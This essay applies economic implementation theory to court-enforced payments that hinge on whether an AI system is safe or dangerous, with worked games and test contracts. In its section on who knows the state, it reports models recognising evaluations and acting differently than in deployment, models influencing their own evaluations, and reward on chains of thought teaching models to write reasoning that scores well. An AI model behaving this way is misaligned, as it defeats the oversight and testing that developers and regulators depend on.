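# When can payments conditioned on unobservable AI safety states be implemented?

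## Hidden safety states and what it means to implement a payment

Implementation theory, a branch of economics, studies how to design rules that bring about a desired outcome when their enforcer cannot observe the facts on which the outcome should depend. It grew out of Leonid Hurwicz's work in the 1960s and 1970s. Maskin's (2007) Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, describes the wider field as a kind of engineering in which the theorist starts from a goal and asks whether any institution could reach it. Economists have asked this about auctions, public goods and building contracts. The question also arises for advanced AI, because a regulator, insurer or investor may want a developer to pay more if its system is dangerous and less if it is safe, but no court can tell which it is.

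A developer has an AI system that is either safe (S) or dangerous (D). "Dangerous" means that the system, in its current form, is liable to cause serious harm in use, even if it never does. A regulator wants the developer to pay nothing in S and to pay 100 (say, 100 million dollars) into a public fund in D. A short statute would be enough if the court could see the state, but the court sees only what the parties tell it, the evidence they hand over, and public events such as accidents.

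### Partial and full implementation

The safety state is the fact the payment should depend on, here S or D. A payment rule is a function f that specifies what each party should pay in each safety state. In the example, the developer should pay f(S) = 0 and f(D) = 100, and the auditor should pay nothing in either state. A mechanism consists of a set of messages for each party to choose from and an outcome function that turns each combination of messages, along with any public evidence, into payments.

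To predict what the parties will do, economists mostly use Nash equilibrium, a combination of messages in which no party would do better by changing only its own message. Let u(a, θ) be what a party gets from outcome a in state θ, and let h be the outcome function. A combination of messages m is a Nash equilibrium in state θ if, for every party and every other message m′ it could send, u(h(m), θ) is at least as large as u(h(m with m′ in place of the party's own message), θ). Because the court cannot tell S from D, the available messages and the payments attached to them are the same in both states, so the state enters only through the parties' preferences.

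Partial implementation means that, in each state, the mechanism has at least one equilibrium with the desired outcome. Full implementation means that an equilibrium exists in each state and that every equilibrium gives the desired outcome. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, focus mostly on full implementation. They also define "weak" implementation, which, unlike partial implementation, requires every equilibrium outcome to be a desired one. For a rule that prescribes a single outcome in each state, weak and full implementation are equivalent.

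A small game shows the difference. Suppose the developer and the auditor both know the state, and the court asks each of them to report it. If the reports match, the developer pays what the rule prescribes for the reported state. If they differ, the court fines each party 150 and collects nothing else. The table lists the developer's payoff first and the auditor's second.

| | Auditor reports S | Auditor reports D |
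|---|---|---|
| **Developer reports S** | 0, 0 | −150, −150 |
| **Developer reports D** | −150, −150 | −100, 0 |

Suppose the system is dangerous. If the auditor reports D, the developer pays 100 if it reports D and 150 if it reports S, so it reports D. The auditor has no reason to change its report either, so agreeing on the truth is an equilibrium. But if the auditor reports S, the developer pays nothing if it also reports S and 150 if it reports D. The auditor would also pay 150 if it alone switched to D, so agreeing on the false report is an equilibrium too. In a third equilibrium, both randomise and contradict each other half the time. The mechanism therefore implements the payment rule partially but not fully.

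Changing the fine does not help. If the fine is below 100, the developer does better by reporting S whatever the auditor reports, so even the truthful equilibrium in D disappears. If it is above 100, both agreements remain equilibria however large the fine is. The problem is that the payoff table is the same in both states. The parties care only about money, and their payoffs do not depend on whether the system is safe, so any equilibrium in S is also an equilibrium in D.

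Adding informed witnesses does not solve this problem either. With three parties who know the state, the court can follow the majority and drop the fines. Unanimous truth is then an equilibrium because a lone dissenter changes nothing. But Maskin and Sjostrom point out that this kind of scheme also has many untruthful equilibria. If all three parties report S when the state is D, a lone dissenter again changes nothing.

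Partial implementation may well be good enough in practice when nobody has much at stake, since the truth is the natural thing to agree on. In the example, though, the false agreement saves the developer 100 and costs the auditor nothing, and the developer could share the saving with the auditor. Maskin and Sjostrom also note that behaviour in experiments depends on things that should not matter, even the labels on the strategies. A payment of this size should not rely on the hope that both parties will pick the truthful equilibrium, which the developer likes less.

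Full implementation is possible in other settings. Maskin gives an example with two energy consumers, Alice and Bob, who know which of two states holds, and an energy authority that does not. The authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Their rankings, from best to worst, are these:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| **Bob** | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

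Asking Alice and Bob for the state fails because Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so each would always name the state that suits them. Instead, the authority lets Alice choose between Top and Bottom and Bob between Left and Right. Top and Left give oil, Top and Right give coal, Bottom and Left give nuclear power, and Bottom and Right give gas. In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does. Alice prefers oil to nuclear power, so she chooses Top, and they get oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does. Bob prefers gas to nuclear power, so he chooses Right, and they get gas. Each state therefore has only one equilibrium, which gives the outcome the authority wants in that state.

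The authority relies on coal and nuclear power rather than on inspecting the state. It never wants either option chosen, but both are useful because Alice and Bob rank them differently in the two states. The game between developer and auditor has no such options, because a fine of 150 is equally unwelcome in S and in D.

Full implementation does not require honesty, because what matters to the regulator is the payment. If a mechanism treats every report of "safe" as "dangerous" and vice versa, it may produce the right payments even though the parties always misreport. *Reasoning about Social Choice Functions* (2011) shows, with only two voters and two alternatives, that truthful reporting can be an equilibrium of a game that does not implement the rule, and that a game can implement the rule even if truthful reporting is not an equilibrium.

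### Who knows the state

The game above assumed that the developer and auditor both know whether the system is safe. When a court doesn't know this, what everyone else knows can still vary widely, and different results apply in each case.

Economists call a state observable but unverifiable when several parties know it but cannot prove it to a court. For example, an auditor who has worked inside a lab for months may be as sure as the developer that a system is dangerous, but have only an opinion to offer as evidence. The court can then check one informed party's report against another's, and the theory of Nash implementation gives the conditions under which this works.

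In other cases only the developer knows the state, so nobody can contradict its report. If that report determines whether it pays 0 or 100, the developer will report S in either state. The rules must therefore be incentive compatible, meaning that no party can gain by misreporting what it privately knows. Maskin and Sjostrom add that incentive compatibility is necessary but not sufficient for full implementation, because a mechanism can have bad equilibria alongside the truthful one.

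It may also be that nobody, including the developer, knows the state. If everyone has the same information in S as in D, they send the same messages in both, and the court orders the same payments. The court can distinguish the states only through something that turns out differently in them, such as a revealing test or an accident. If everyone puts the chance of D at 10 per cent, the regulator could charge a flat 10, the average payment under the rule, but a safe developer would then pay 10 too much and a dangerous one 90 too little.

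Alignment, meaning whether a system pursues the aims its developer intended, may well be unknown in this last sense. Developers judge it mainly by a model's behaviour, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now distinguish test settings from real deployment more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. It also warns that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. The problem does not seem to be fading with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

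Developers admit to the same uncertainty. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes the registration statement that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, filed ahead of its planned share offering. The company warned that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misaligned behaviour. It also warned that models able to influence their own evaluations could lead it to deploy systems whose behaviour it cannot adequately verify. Companies list whatever might go wrong in such filings to protect themselves against later lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely the failure is. But it does make it hard to assume that the developer knows whether its system is in S or D.

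Even a developer may not know some facts about its own training process. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8 per cent of a model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) to the reward function, which calculates the score that training is designed to increase. The error went unnoticed long enough to affect Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the later Claude Mythos. If a reward depends on the written reasoning, a model may learn to write whatever scores well, which makes the reasoning a poorer guide to what the model is doing. If a contract had required Anthropic to say whether such exposure had occurred before the error was discovered, Anthropic would have honestly but wrongly said no.

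The developer still knows more than the public. It has run more tests and seen more failures, and may reasonably estimate the chance of danger at 30 per cent when outsiders estimate it at 10 per cent. Usually, the developer probably has private evidence about the safety state but does not know the state itself, so a mechanism can at most elicit that evidence.

### Hidden states and hidden actions

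So far we have taken the safety of the developer's system as given, but it depends partly on what the developer does. The system's safety is a hidden state, and the care the developer took is a hidden action. Luck also affects safety, so a careful developer may end up with a dangerous system and a careless one with a safe system.

Suppose careful testing and monitoring cost the developer 20 and raise the chance that the system is safe from 60 to 90 per cent. If the court could enforce the payment rule, the developer would expect to pay 10 with these precautions and 40 without them. The precautions would save 30 and cost 20, so the developer would take them. The rule would charge the developer if the system is dangerous and also give the developer a reason to reduce that risk.

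If the court can see the developer's testing records but not the safety state, a fine of 30 for missing tests would have the same effect on care as the payment rule. It would not implement that rule, because one careful developer in ten would have a dangerous system and pay nothing. If the court sees neither the care nor the state, a flat charge leaves the developer better off skipping the tests. In practice, safety depends partly on the state and partly on the developer's actions. The model already exists, with whatever tendencies training has given it, but the developer continues to make choices about monitoring, access limits and whether to pause after any contract is signed.

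In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations and stronger monitoring, and restored limited access several weeks before publishing the account. In this case, the model's tendency to fail in these ways was a hidden state, and the testing, monitoring and pausing were actions.

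Who knew about the problem also changed over time. According to OpenAI, no one had found it through the company's tests before the internal use. Between discovery and publication, the company knew of a pattern of failures that outsiders had little means of observing. After publication, the public could read about the failures but had to rely largely on the company's word. A payment conditioned on this property would have faced a different difficulty at each stage, even though the model was the same.

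### Four questions for any scheme

Whether a payment can follow a hidden safety state depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Who knows the state? It may be several parties, the developer alone, or nobody.
2. Whose preferences change with it? Between paying 0 and paying 100 the developer chooses 0 in S and in D alike. A promise to pay after an accident is different, because it costs more to a developer who knows that its system is dangerous. Maskin's monotonicity condition makes precise what sort of change full implementation in Nash equilibrium needs.
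3. What can anyone prove to the court? Test records or an accident may be provable where the safety state is not, and both liability and insurance lean on such substitutes.
4. What can the court collect? If the rule prescribes 100 and the developer has assets of 40, the developer pays 40, however well the mechanism has identified the state.

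## Maskin monotonicity and the limit on pure money payments

When the developer and the auditor both report that a dangerous system is safe, neither gains by telling the truth alone. To break up this agreement, the court must be able to offer one of them something worth taking only if the system is dangerous. *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin, 1999) generalizes this requirement into a condition that economists call Maskin monotonicity. It had circulated as a working paper since 1977.

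The definition relies on lower contour sets. Party i's lower contour set at outcome a in state θ contains every outcome that i likes no better than a in that state:

L_i(a, θ) = {b : u_i(a, θ) ≥ u_i(b, θ)}

A payment rule f is Maskin monotonic if, whenever it prescribes a in state θ, it also prescribes a in every state θ′ where L_i(a, θ′) contains L_i(a, θ) for every party i. That is, the rule must keep prescribing a as long as a has not fallen relative to any other outcome in any party's ranking.

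The same condition is easier to use when turned round. If f(θ) and f(θ′) differ, there must be a party i and an outcome b such that

u_i(f(θ), θ) ≥ u_i(b, θ) and u_i(b, θ′) > u_i(f(θ), θ′).

*Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) calls this party a "whistle-blower" or "test agent" and b a "test allocation". Where outcomes are payments, b is a test contract. If everyone claims that the state is θ, the test agent prefers b to the outcome prescribed for θ when the state is really θ′, but not when the claim is true.

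Maskin's energy example satisfies the condition. The authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Alice prefers oil to nuclear power in state 1 but nuclear power to oil in state 2, so offering her nuclear power exposes a false claim of state 1. The same offer to Bob exposes a false claim of state 2, because he prefers gas to nuclear power in state 2 but nuclear power to gas in state 1.

### Why the condition is necessary

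To prove this, suppose a mechanism fully implements f, and let m be an equilibrium in state θ that gives a = f(θ). Since m is an equilibrium, any outcome that party i can reach by changing only its own message is no better for i than a in θ, so it lies in L_i(a, θ). Now take a state θ′ in which each party's lower contour set at a contains the one in θ. The outcomes i can reach then also lie in L_i(a, θ′), so no party gains by deviating, and m is an equilibrium in θ′ too. Full implementation requires every equilibrium outcome in θ′ to be f(θ′), so f(θ′) = a.

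The argument does not depend on the form of the mechanism, so it also applies to mechanisms with longer questionnaires or more elaborate fines. Chen and colleagues add that the condition is necessary even if the designer worries only about equilibria in which nobody randomises.

### Maskin's mechanism

Monotonicity is also nearly sufficient. By Maskin's theorem, a mechanism with three or more parties can fully implement any monotonic rule that also satisfies "no veto power", which requires the rule to prescribe an outcome whenever all parties, or all but one, rank it first. The 1977 version lacked a complete proof, which other economists supplied in the 1980s.

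The proof constructs a mechanism, and *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) stresses that the same construction works in any setting. The version in Maskin and Sjostrom's survey is easy to apply to the example. Suppose an insurer also knows whether the system is safe. The developer, the auditor and the insurer each name a state, an outcome and a whole number from 1 to 3. The court then follows three rules.

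1. If all three name the same state and the outcome prescribed for it, the court orders that outcome.
2. If two of them do so and one dissents, the court looks at the outcome the dissenter has named. It orders that outcome only if the dissenter would like it no better than the prescribed one in the state that the other two named. Otherwise it orders the prescribed outcome.
3. In all other cases, the court adds up the numbers and divides by three. The remainder picks out one party, and that party gets the outcome it named.

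Telling the truth is an equilibrium because a lone dissenter can obtain only outcomes it likes no better than the prescribed one. If all three agree on a false state and the payment would be wrong, monotonicity guarantees that one of them is a test agent. That party can name its test contract, which the court will order under rule 2, so the false agreement is not an equilibrium.

The remaining danger is an equilibrium in which the parties disagree. In any disagreement, at least two of the three could each get their favourite outcome by choosing a number that makes them the winner under rule 3. They have no reason to do so only if they already have that outcome. In that case at least two parties rank the outcome first, so no veto power ensures that it is the prescribed one. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that no veto power usually holds trivially when parties compete for money or goods, because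 each wants everything for itself and so no two have the same favourite.

The no-veto-power condition is not strictly necessary for implementation. A rule that permits every outcome all parties like at least as well as the status quo violates the condition but can still be implemented. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) recounts that Moore and Repullo found a condition in 1990 that is both necessary and sufficient. They modify rule 2 by having the court remove from a dissenter's options any outcome that might satisfy everybody in a state where that outcome is wrong.

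Monotonicity is harder to satisfy when the court must allow for more possible preferences. If there are at least three possible outcomes and the parties may rank them in any strict order, the only single-valued rules that satisfy monotonicity are dictatorial, meaning that one party always gets its favourite. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a related result by Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin. When the possible preferences are varied enough, any single-valued rule that can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium can also be implemented by a mechanism in which honesty is best whatever the others do. Few attractive rules meet that standard. A regulator who only has to tell S from D has a much easier task because two states require few comparisons, but preferences may vary too little between them.

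### What changes with two parties

Rule 2 works because the court can identify the dissenter when the other two reports match. With only a developer and an auditor, if one reports "safe" and the other "dangerous", the court cannot tell whose report is false, so it needs an outcome that deters both from misreporting. If the developer reports S and the auditor reports D, the developer must pay at least 100, as in the report-matching game, and the auditor must gain nothing, because its alarm may be false.

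Maskin and Sjostrom note that most economic settings meet this extra requirement. Here, a fine of 150 on each party meets it if the court can collect the fine. Outside such settings, if two parties may rank the outcomes in any strict order, every implementable rule that never picks an outcome when both prefer another is dictatorial. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) proves a similar result for two parties who choose a point between 0 and 1, if small changes in their messages must have only small effects on the outcome. Both theorems assume a wide range of possible preferences, so they do not rule out a scheme with two states and fines.

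### Payments in money alone

Suppose the court can order only payments of money, and each party cares only about its own payment and prefers more money to less in both S and D. If outcome a leaves party i with an amount x, then in both states i's lower contour set at a consists of all outcomes that leave i with x or less. Monotonicity therefore requires f(D) = f(S).

In this case, a court can fully implement only constant payment rules. It can charge every developer nothing, or 100, or the flat 10 that a regulator might choose when the chance of danger is 10 per cent, but it cannot charge 0 in S and 100 in D. This is why the game in which the developer and auditor report the state failed whatever the fine, and why adding a third informed witness did not help.

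A developer with a dangerous system may expect lawsuits, lost customers and worse. However large those losses are, they do not affect its choice between paying 0 and paying 100 if it bears them whatever the court orders. Lotteries over money do not help either, unless the parties' attitudes to risk change with the state.

The result does not depend on using Nash equilibrium as the theory of behaviour. A game consists of the parties, their possible messages, the payments attached to those messages, and the parties' preferences over the payments. Here all of these are the same in S and D, so the court is running the same game in both states. Any solution concept that predicts behaviour from these elements must therefore make the same predictions in both. The argument covers dominant strategies, every refinement of Nash equilibrium, and mechanisms in which the parties move in sequence. It also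 covers "virtual" implementation, which requires only that the right outcome occur with a probability close to one. Maskin and Sjostrom state the general principle that if an implementable rule prescribes different outcomes in two states, some party must rank some pair of outcomes differently in them.

The result concerns only full implementation, so a mechanism may still have a truthful equilibrium alongside a false one. It does not apply to an auditor who dislikes lying, because reporting "safe" is then more unpleasant in D than in S. Nor does it apply to a party that can produce hard evidence in one state but not the other. Using claims whose value depends on the safety state is another way to avoid the result.

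### Contracts that depend on an incident

Suppose an accident of some kind is easy to prove in court and happens within a year with probability 1 per cent if the system is safe (S) and 20 per cent if it is dangerous (D). The developer and the auditor know the state and care about expected money. A promise to pay money after an accident is then worth more to them in D than in S, and the court can use such promises to build test contracts.

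The auditor can accept a contract to pay 5 now and receive 50 if an incident occurs. The contract is worth −5 + 0.01 × 50 = −4.5 in S and −5 + 0.20 × 50 = +5 in D. An informed auditor who would otherwise receive nothing will accept it only if a claim of S is false.

The developer's contract, "pay 99 now and 50 on an incident", costs 99 + 0.01 × 50 = 99.5 in expectation in S and 99 + 0.20 × 50 = 109 in D. A developer charged 100 will prefer this contract if its system is safe and the plain charge if it is dangerous, so choosing the contract shows that a claim of D is false.

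With these two contracts, the payment rule satisfies Maskin monotonicity, and a small game is enough to implement it. The auditor reports S or D. The developer reports S, reports D, or takes its test contract, and the court applies the following rules:

- A developer that reports S pays nothing if the auditor agrees and 150 if the auditor reports D.
- A developer that reports D pays 100 whatever the auditor reports.
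- An auditor who reports D when the developer does not must take the auditor's contract.
- An auditor who reports S when the developer reports D pays a fine of 1.
- In all other cases the auditor neither pays nor receives anything.

The tables show what the developer and the auditor can expect, in that order. If the system is safe:

| State S | Auditor reports S | Auditor reports D |
|---|---|---|
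| **Developer reports S** | 0, 0 | −150, −4.5 |
| **Developer reports D** | −100, −1 | −100, 0 |
| **Developer takes its contract** | −99.5, 0 | −99.5, −4.5 |

If it is dangerous:

| State D | Auditor reports S | Auditor reports D |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer reports S** | 0, 0 | −150, 5 |
| **Developer reports D** | −100, −1 | −100, 0 |
| **Developer takes its contract** | −109, 0 | −109, 5 |

In state S, the developer never reports D, because its contract is cheaper whatever the auditor does. The auditor knows this and reports S to avoid losing 4.5. The developer then reports S too and pays nothing. In state D, the auditor does better by reporting D whatever the developer does, so the developer's best reply is to report D and pay 100. Each state has exactly one equilibrium, even if the parties can randomise, and it gives the payment the regulator wants.

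Nobody takes a test contract in either equilibrium, and the court collects 100 from a dangerous developer immediately, whether or not an accident happens later. The possibility of an accident matters only because it affects what the parties would do after a false report. If the auditor does take its contract, the court can pay the 50 out of what it has collected from the developer, which is at least 99.

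The court does not need to know the two probabilities exactly. The auditor's contract breaks even at an accident probability of 10 per cent, so it works as long as the true figure is below 10 per cent in S and above it in D. The developer's contract breaks even at 2 per cent. If 2 per cent seems too close to the 1 per cent expected in S, the court can instead offer "pay 95 now and 50 on an incident", which breaks even at 10 per cent and costs 95.5 in S and 105 in D. But the court needs both parties to know the state, or at least to be confident enough of it that their probability estimates fall on the right side of these thresholds.

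### Which contracts the court may use

Some change in preferences is necessary under any solution concept, but Nash implementation needs a change that involves the prescribed outcome. For example, the law might let the court charge people after an incident but not pay them. The developer's preferences would still differ between the states. If its system is safe, it would rather pay 50 after an incident than 5 now, because the later payment costs 0.5 on average. If the system is dangerous, the later payment costs 10 on average, so the developer would rather pay 5 now.

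Yet no contract can expose a false claim of S. To do so, a contract would have to be worth at most zero in S and more than zero in D, but every contract the court may now use is worth at least as much in S as in D. The payment rule is therefore not Maskin monotonic, so no mechanism fully implements it in Nash equilibrium.

Stronger assumptions about behaviour may still help here. Palfrey and Srivastava, whose work Maskin and Sjostrom survey, assumed that nobody sends a message if another message is never worse for them and sometimes better. They found that many more rules can then be implemented, including rules that are not monotonic. Chen and colleagues warn that Maskin monotonicity becomes necessary again if such schemes must also withstand slight doubts about the state.

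A court may also be unable to use a contract because nobody would accept the consequences. *Safe implementation* (Gavan and Penta, 2025) studies designers who want every outcome to be acceptable, including those that follow a departure from equilibrium. In one example, three firms each have a monopoly in their own country and know whether demand in the third firm's market is low, medium or high. A competition authority wants to leave the monopolies alone if demand is low and open the markets otherwise. When demand is high, all three firms want the authority to believe it is low, and the authority can stop them from agreeing to say so only if it is prepared to let the heavily indebted third firm go bankrupt. But then a single firm's deviation could also cause the bankruptcy when demand is low. If the authority cannot accept that, it cannot implement the policy.

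Gavan and Penta's condition is stricter than Maskin's because the test contracts must come from the outcomes that are acceptable if the claim is true. The game between developer and auditor has the same weakness. If an auditor mistakenly reports D for a safe system, the developer pays at least 99.5 whatever it does. The court cannot remove this risk by lowering the fine from 150 to, say, 50, because a dangerous developer would then report S and pay the fine.

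### How large the difference in value can be

The strength of a test contract depends on how much its value changes with the state. Consider any contract that gives a party t now and r on an incident, where either amount may be negative. If p_S and p_D are the probabilities of an incident in the two states, the contract is worth t + p_S r in S and t + p_D r in D. The difference between them is

(p_D − p_S) × r.

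The payment has now dropped out. If C is the largest payment on an incident that the court can collect, the value can differ between the states by at most (p_D − p_S) × C. With the numbers used so far, this is 0.19 × 50 = 9.5, which is the distance from −4.5 to 5 and also from 99.5 to 109. If the court can prove several kinds of event, it does best to attach the payment to all those that are more likely in D than in S. The bound then uses the sum of their differences in probability.

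The bound depends on the absolute difference between the probabilities. Suppose the accident happens once in 100,000 years in S and once in 1,000 years in D. A dangerous system is then a hundred times as likely to cause it, but the difference is only 0.00099 a year. A payment of 50 million dollars creates a swing of 49,500 dollars. A larger payment helps only if the developer, or whoever else owes it, is still solvent after the accident.

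In theory, any swing above zero is enough, because an equilibrium breaks down if one party can gain even a dollar by deviating. In practice, the swing has to outweigh the trouble of making a challenge and any doubts about the probabilities, and it may also have to outweigh a bribe. Nash equilibrium rules out only deviations by one party at a time, and the auditor in the example gains just 5 by exposing a false claim that saves the developer 100. The developer could offer the auditor 6 to report S and still be 94 better off.

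Such a bribe would be unprofitable only if the auditor's contract were worth at least 100 in D and no more than zero in S. The contract's value would have to differ by at least 100 between the two states, so the payment on an incident would have to be at least 100 / 0.19, or about 526. A court may not be able to secure a sum more than five times the charge it wants to enforce. The true requirement is probably lower because bribes are illegal and a party cannot sue for one, but an auditor who depends on the developer for future work may not need an explicit bribe.

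### Integer games and finite mechanisms

The game with test contracts is small because the example has only two states. Maskin's general mechanism relies on rule 3 to eliminate unwanted equilibria, and many economists find this rule hard to take seriously. In Maskin's original version, the rule is an integer game, in which the party that names the highest number gets its favourite outcome. Since there is no highest number, everyone always wants to name a higher one, and no equilibrium exists. The proof rules out the wrong payments only because there is no prediction in these cases. This doesn't help a regulator who wants to know what a developer and an auditor will do when they disagree.

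The version with the numbers 1 to 3 avoids the endless contest, but each party can still pick a winning number whatever the others choose, so no combination of definite choices is stable. The parties can randomise instead, as in the third equilibrium of the report-matching game, but the resulting equilibrium may produce the wrong payments.

Matthew Jackson supported this criticism in 1992 with an example that Chen and colleagues repeat. Two people choose among outcomes a, b, c and d. In both states, the first person ranks a first, b second, and c and d tied for last. The second person ranks them a, b, d, c in the first state, but b, then a, then c and d tied in the second. The rule prescribes a in the first state and c in the second. It is monotonic because the second person would choose b if the first person falsely claimed the first state, and d if the first person falsely claimed the second.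 But any finite mechanism that implements the rule when people don't randomize their choices also has an equilibrium in the second state where they do randomize and sometimes don't get c. This is less surprising given that both people rank c last in that state, tied with d.

Chen and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the designer can use lotteries and fines. A finite mechanism can then fully implement a single-valued rule in Nash equilibrium if and only if the rule is Maskin monotonic, even with only two parties and even if they may randomise. Each party reports its own preferences and, separately, everyone's preferences, rather than naming an integer.

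The court picks a pair of parties at random and compares their reports about everyone's preferences. If the reports match and the second party's own preferences do not imply a challenge to the first party's report, the court orders the prescribed outcome. If those preferences do imply a challenge, the court usually orders the second party's test contract. With a small probability, it instead uses a lottery designed so that each party does best by reporting its own preferences truthfully. The court also fines parties whose reports about each other conflict.

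These rules remove the unwanted equilibria in three steps. First, if a party is certain to report its own preferences truthfully, the fines lead everyone else to report those preferences truthfully too. Second, all parties' reports must then agree on a single state. Third, nobody challenges that state in equilibrium. If it led to the wrong payment, monotonicity guarantees that a test agent would want to challenge the state, so the payment must be right. No one pays a fine in equilibrium.

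This is a good answer to Jackson's objection, but it can require large fines. In the mechanism for two or more parties, each fine must exceed the largest gain that anyone could make by changing the outcome. In a dispute over 100 million dollars, the court would have to be able to collect fines on that scale from both the developer and the auditor. With three or more parties, the fines can be as small as the designer likes, provided the rule is already monotonic without them. The theorem does not help with payments in money alone, because each party then has the same preferences in S as in D and so has nothing different to report.

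A further objection is that real people do not calculate equilibria. Maskin (2011), in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, replies that the weaknesses of Nash equilibrium matter far less in mechanism design than in most other uses of game theory. The small game above partly supports him, since the auditor of a dangerous system need not predict the developer's report, but the general finite mechanism is harder for players to work out.

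Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, therefore study parties that learn by trial and error. They construct a finite mechanism that implements every Maskin-monotonic rule in correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than Nash equilibrium and lets the parties' choices depend on linked random signals. Earlier work had shown that people reach such equilibria if they keep shifting towards choices they regret not having made. In Banerjee and colleagues' simulations, a buyer and a seller who learned this way arrived at the intended trades without knowing each other's preferences. This learning takes many rounds, but a developer and its auditor might use the mechanism only once for each new model.

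## Sequential and approximate mechanisms when information is imperfect

A payment rule can fail Maskin monotonicity even when the parties' preferences change with the state. This happened when the court could charge people after an incident but not pay them, although the developer's choice between paying 5 now and paying 50 on an incident still depended on the state. Economists have found two ways to use such a change in preference, which are to have the parties act in turn or to accept a small chance of the wrong payment. Both work in theory when everybody knows the state, but a little doubt about the state can make the first fail.

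### The Moore-Repullo mechanism

A Nash equilibrium may rest on a threat that a party would not carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring each party's plan to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points that nobody expects to reach. This leaves fewer unwanted equilibria to eliminate, so the court can implement more rules. John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 that, if the parties know each other's preferences and can pay each other, a sequential mechanism can implement almost any rule.

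*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) explains the mechanism with an example from Oliver Hart and John Moore. A seller has one item, worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both know the quality, but a court does not. The buyer should always get the item and pay what it is worth to him. This rule is not monotonic. The buyer prefers a high-quality item for 10 to a low-quality one for 10, and the seller's preferences never change, so no test contract can expose a false claim of low quality.

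The game has three stages.

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If he announces "high", he pays 14 for the item and the game ends.
2. If he announces "low", the seller can accept this or challenge it. If she accepts, he pays 10 and the game ends.
3. If she challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the item for 6. If he buys it, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, she pays a fine of 9 too, and a coin toss decides who gets the item.

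Suppose the quality is high but the buyer announces "low". If the seller challenges, he pays the fine of 9 whether or not he then buys. Buying gives him 14 − 6 = 8, while refusing gives him an even chance of an item worth 14, or 7 on average, so he buys. The seller therefore gets 15 by challenging and 10 by accepting, so she challenges. The buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, when he would have had 0 if he had told the truth.

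If the quality really is low, buying at 6 gives the buyer 4 and refusing gives him 5, so he refuses. Aghion and colleagues assume the item is worth the same to the seller as to the buyer, so a false challenge leaves her with 5 − 9 = −4 instead of 10, and she does not challenge an honest announcement. Each state has one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the buyer tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

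In the general version, the final choice is between two options x and y, which cost the buyer t_x and t_y. If he has announced θ and the seller claims that the state is φ, the court needs options for which

U(x, θ) − t_x > U(y, θ) − t_y and U(x, φ) − t_x < U(y, φ) − t_y,

where U is what an option is worth to him before payment. Here x is refusing and y is buying at 6. These can be any options that the court is able to enforce, whereas Maskin monotonicity requires a reversal that involves the prescribed outcome itself.

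The same structure makes the developer's payment rule implementable when the court cannot pay people after an incident. A developer that reports D pays 100, and a developer that reports S pays nothing unless the auditor challenges the report. After a challenge, the developer pays 150 and also chooses between paying 5 now and paying 50 if an incident occurs. The auditor receives 10 if the developer chooses to pay now, but pays 10 if the developer chooses to pay only if an incident occurs.

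The chance of an incident is still 1 per cent in S and 20 per cent in D, so the later payment costs 0.5 on average in S and 10 in D. A dangerous developer would choose to pay now. The auditor would therefore challenge a false report, and the developer would lose 155 instead of 100. A safe developer would choose the later payment, so the auditor has no reason to challenge its report. In each state the only subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the payment the regulator wants.

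This does not avoid the limit on payments in money alone, because a choice between two sums paid now would reveal nothing.

### Virtual implementation

Hitoshi Matsushima (1988) and Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen (1991) developed virtual implementation, which accepts a small chance of the wrong payment. A small mechanism for the developer and the auditor shows how it can work, again where the court can charge people after an incident but not pay them.

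The developer chooses between paying 5 now and paying 50 if an incident occurs, and at the same time the auditor reports S or D. With 99 per cent probability, the court ignores the developer's choice and charges it 0 or 100 according to the auditor's report. Otherwise, the court enforces the developer's choice. The auditor pays a fine of 1 if its report does not match the developer's choice. Paying now matches D, and paying if an incident occurs matches S.

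The developer's choice affects its payoff only in the 1 per cent of cases where the court enforces that choice, so the developer picks the option that is cheaper given the true state. The auditor can predict this, so it reports the true state to avoid the fine. This is the only equilibrium, and in it a safe developer almost always pays nothing and a dangerous one almost always pays 100.

This works because the court is now implementing a slightly different rule, which is monotonic. In S the new rule prescribes a 99 per cent chance of paying nothing and a 1 per cent chance of owing 50 on an incident. If the system is dangerous, the developer would prefer a 1 per cent chance of paying 5 now to that 1 per cent chance of owing 50 later. The outcomes under the original rule did not involve this reversal, but those under the new rule do, because they include the later payment with a small probability.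 Like the Moore-Repullo mechanism, virtual implementation therefore needs a reversal somewhere among the enforceable options.

Aghion and colleagues repeat two objections to the approach. First, Matthew Jackson pointed out that it can fail if people's preferences over lotteries are even slightly nonlinear, meaning that they don't weigh each chance exactly in proportion to its size. Second, the court must be willing to enforce outcomes that everyone knows are bad. In the example, it must occasionally let a developer off with 5 after the developer's choice has shown that the system is dangerous. The parties may then want to renegotiate.

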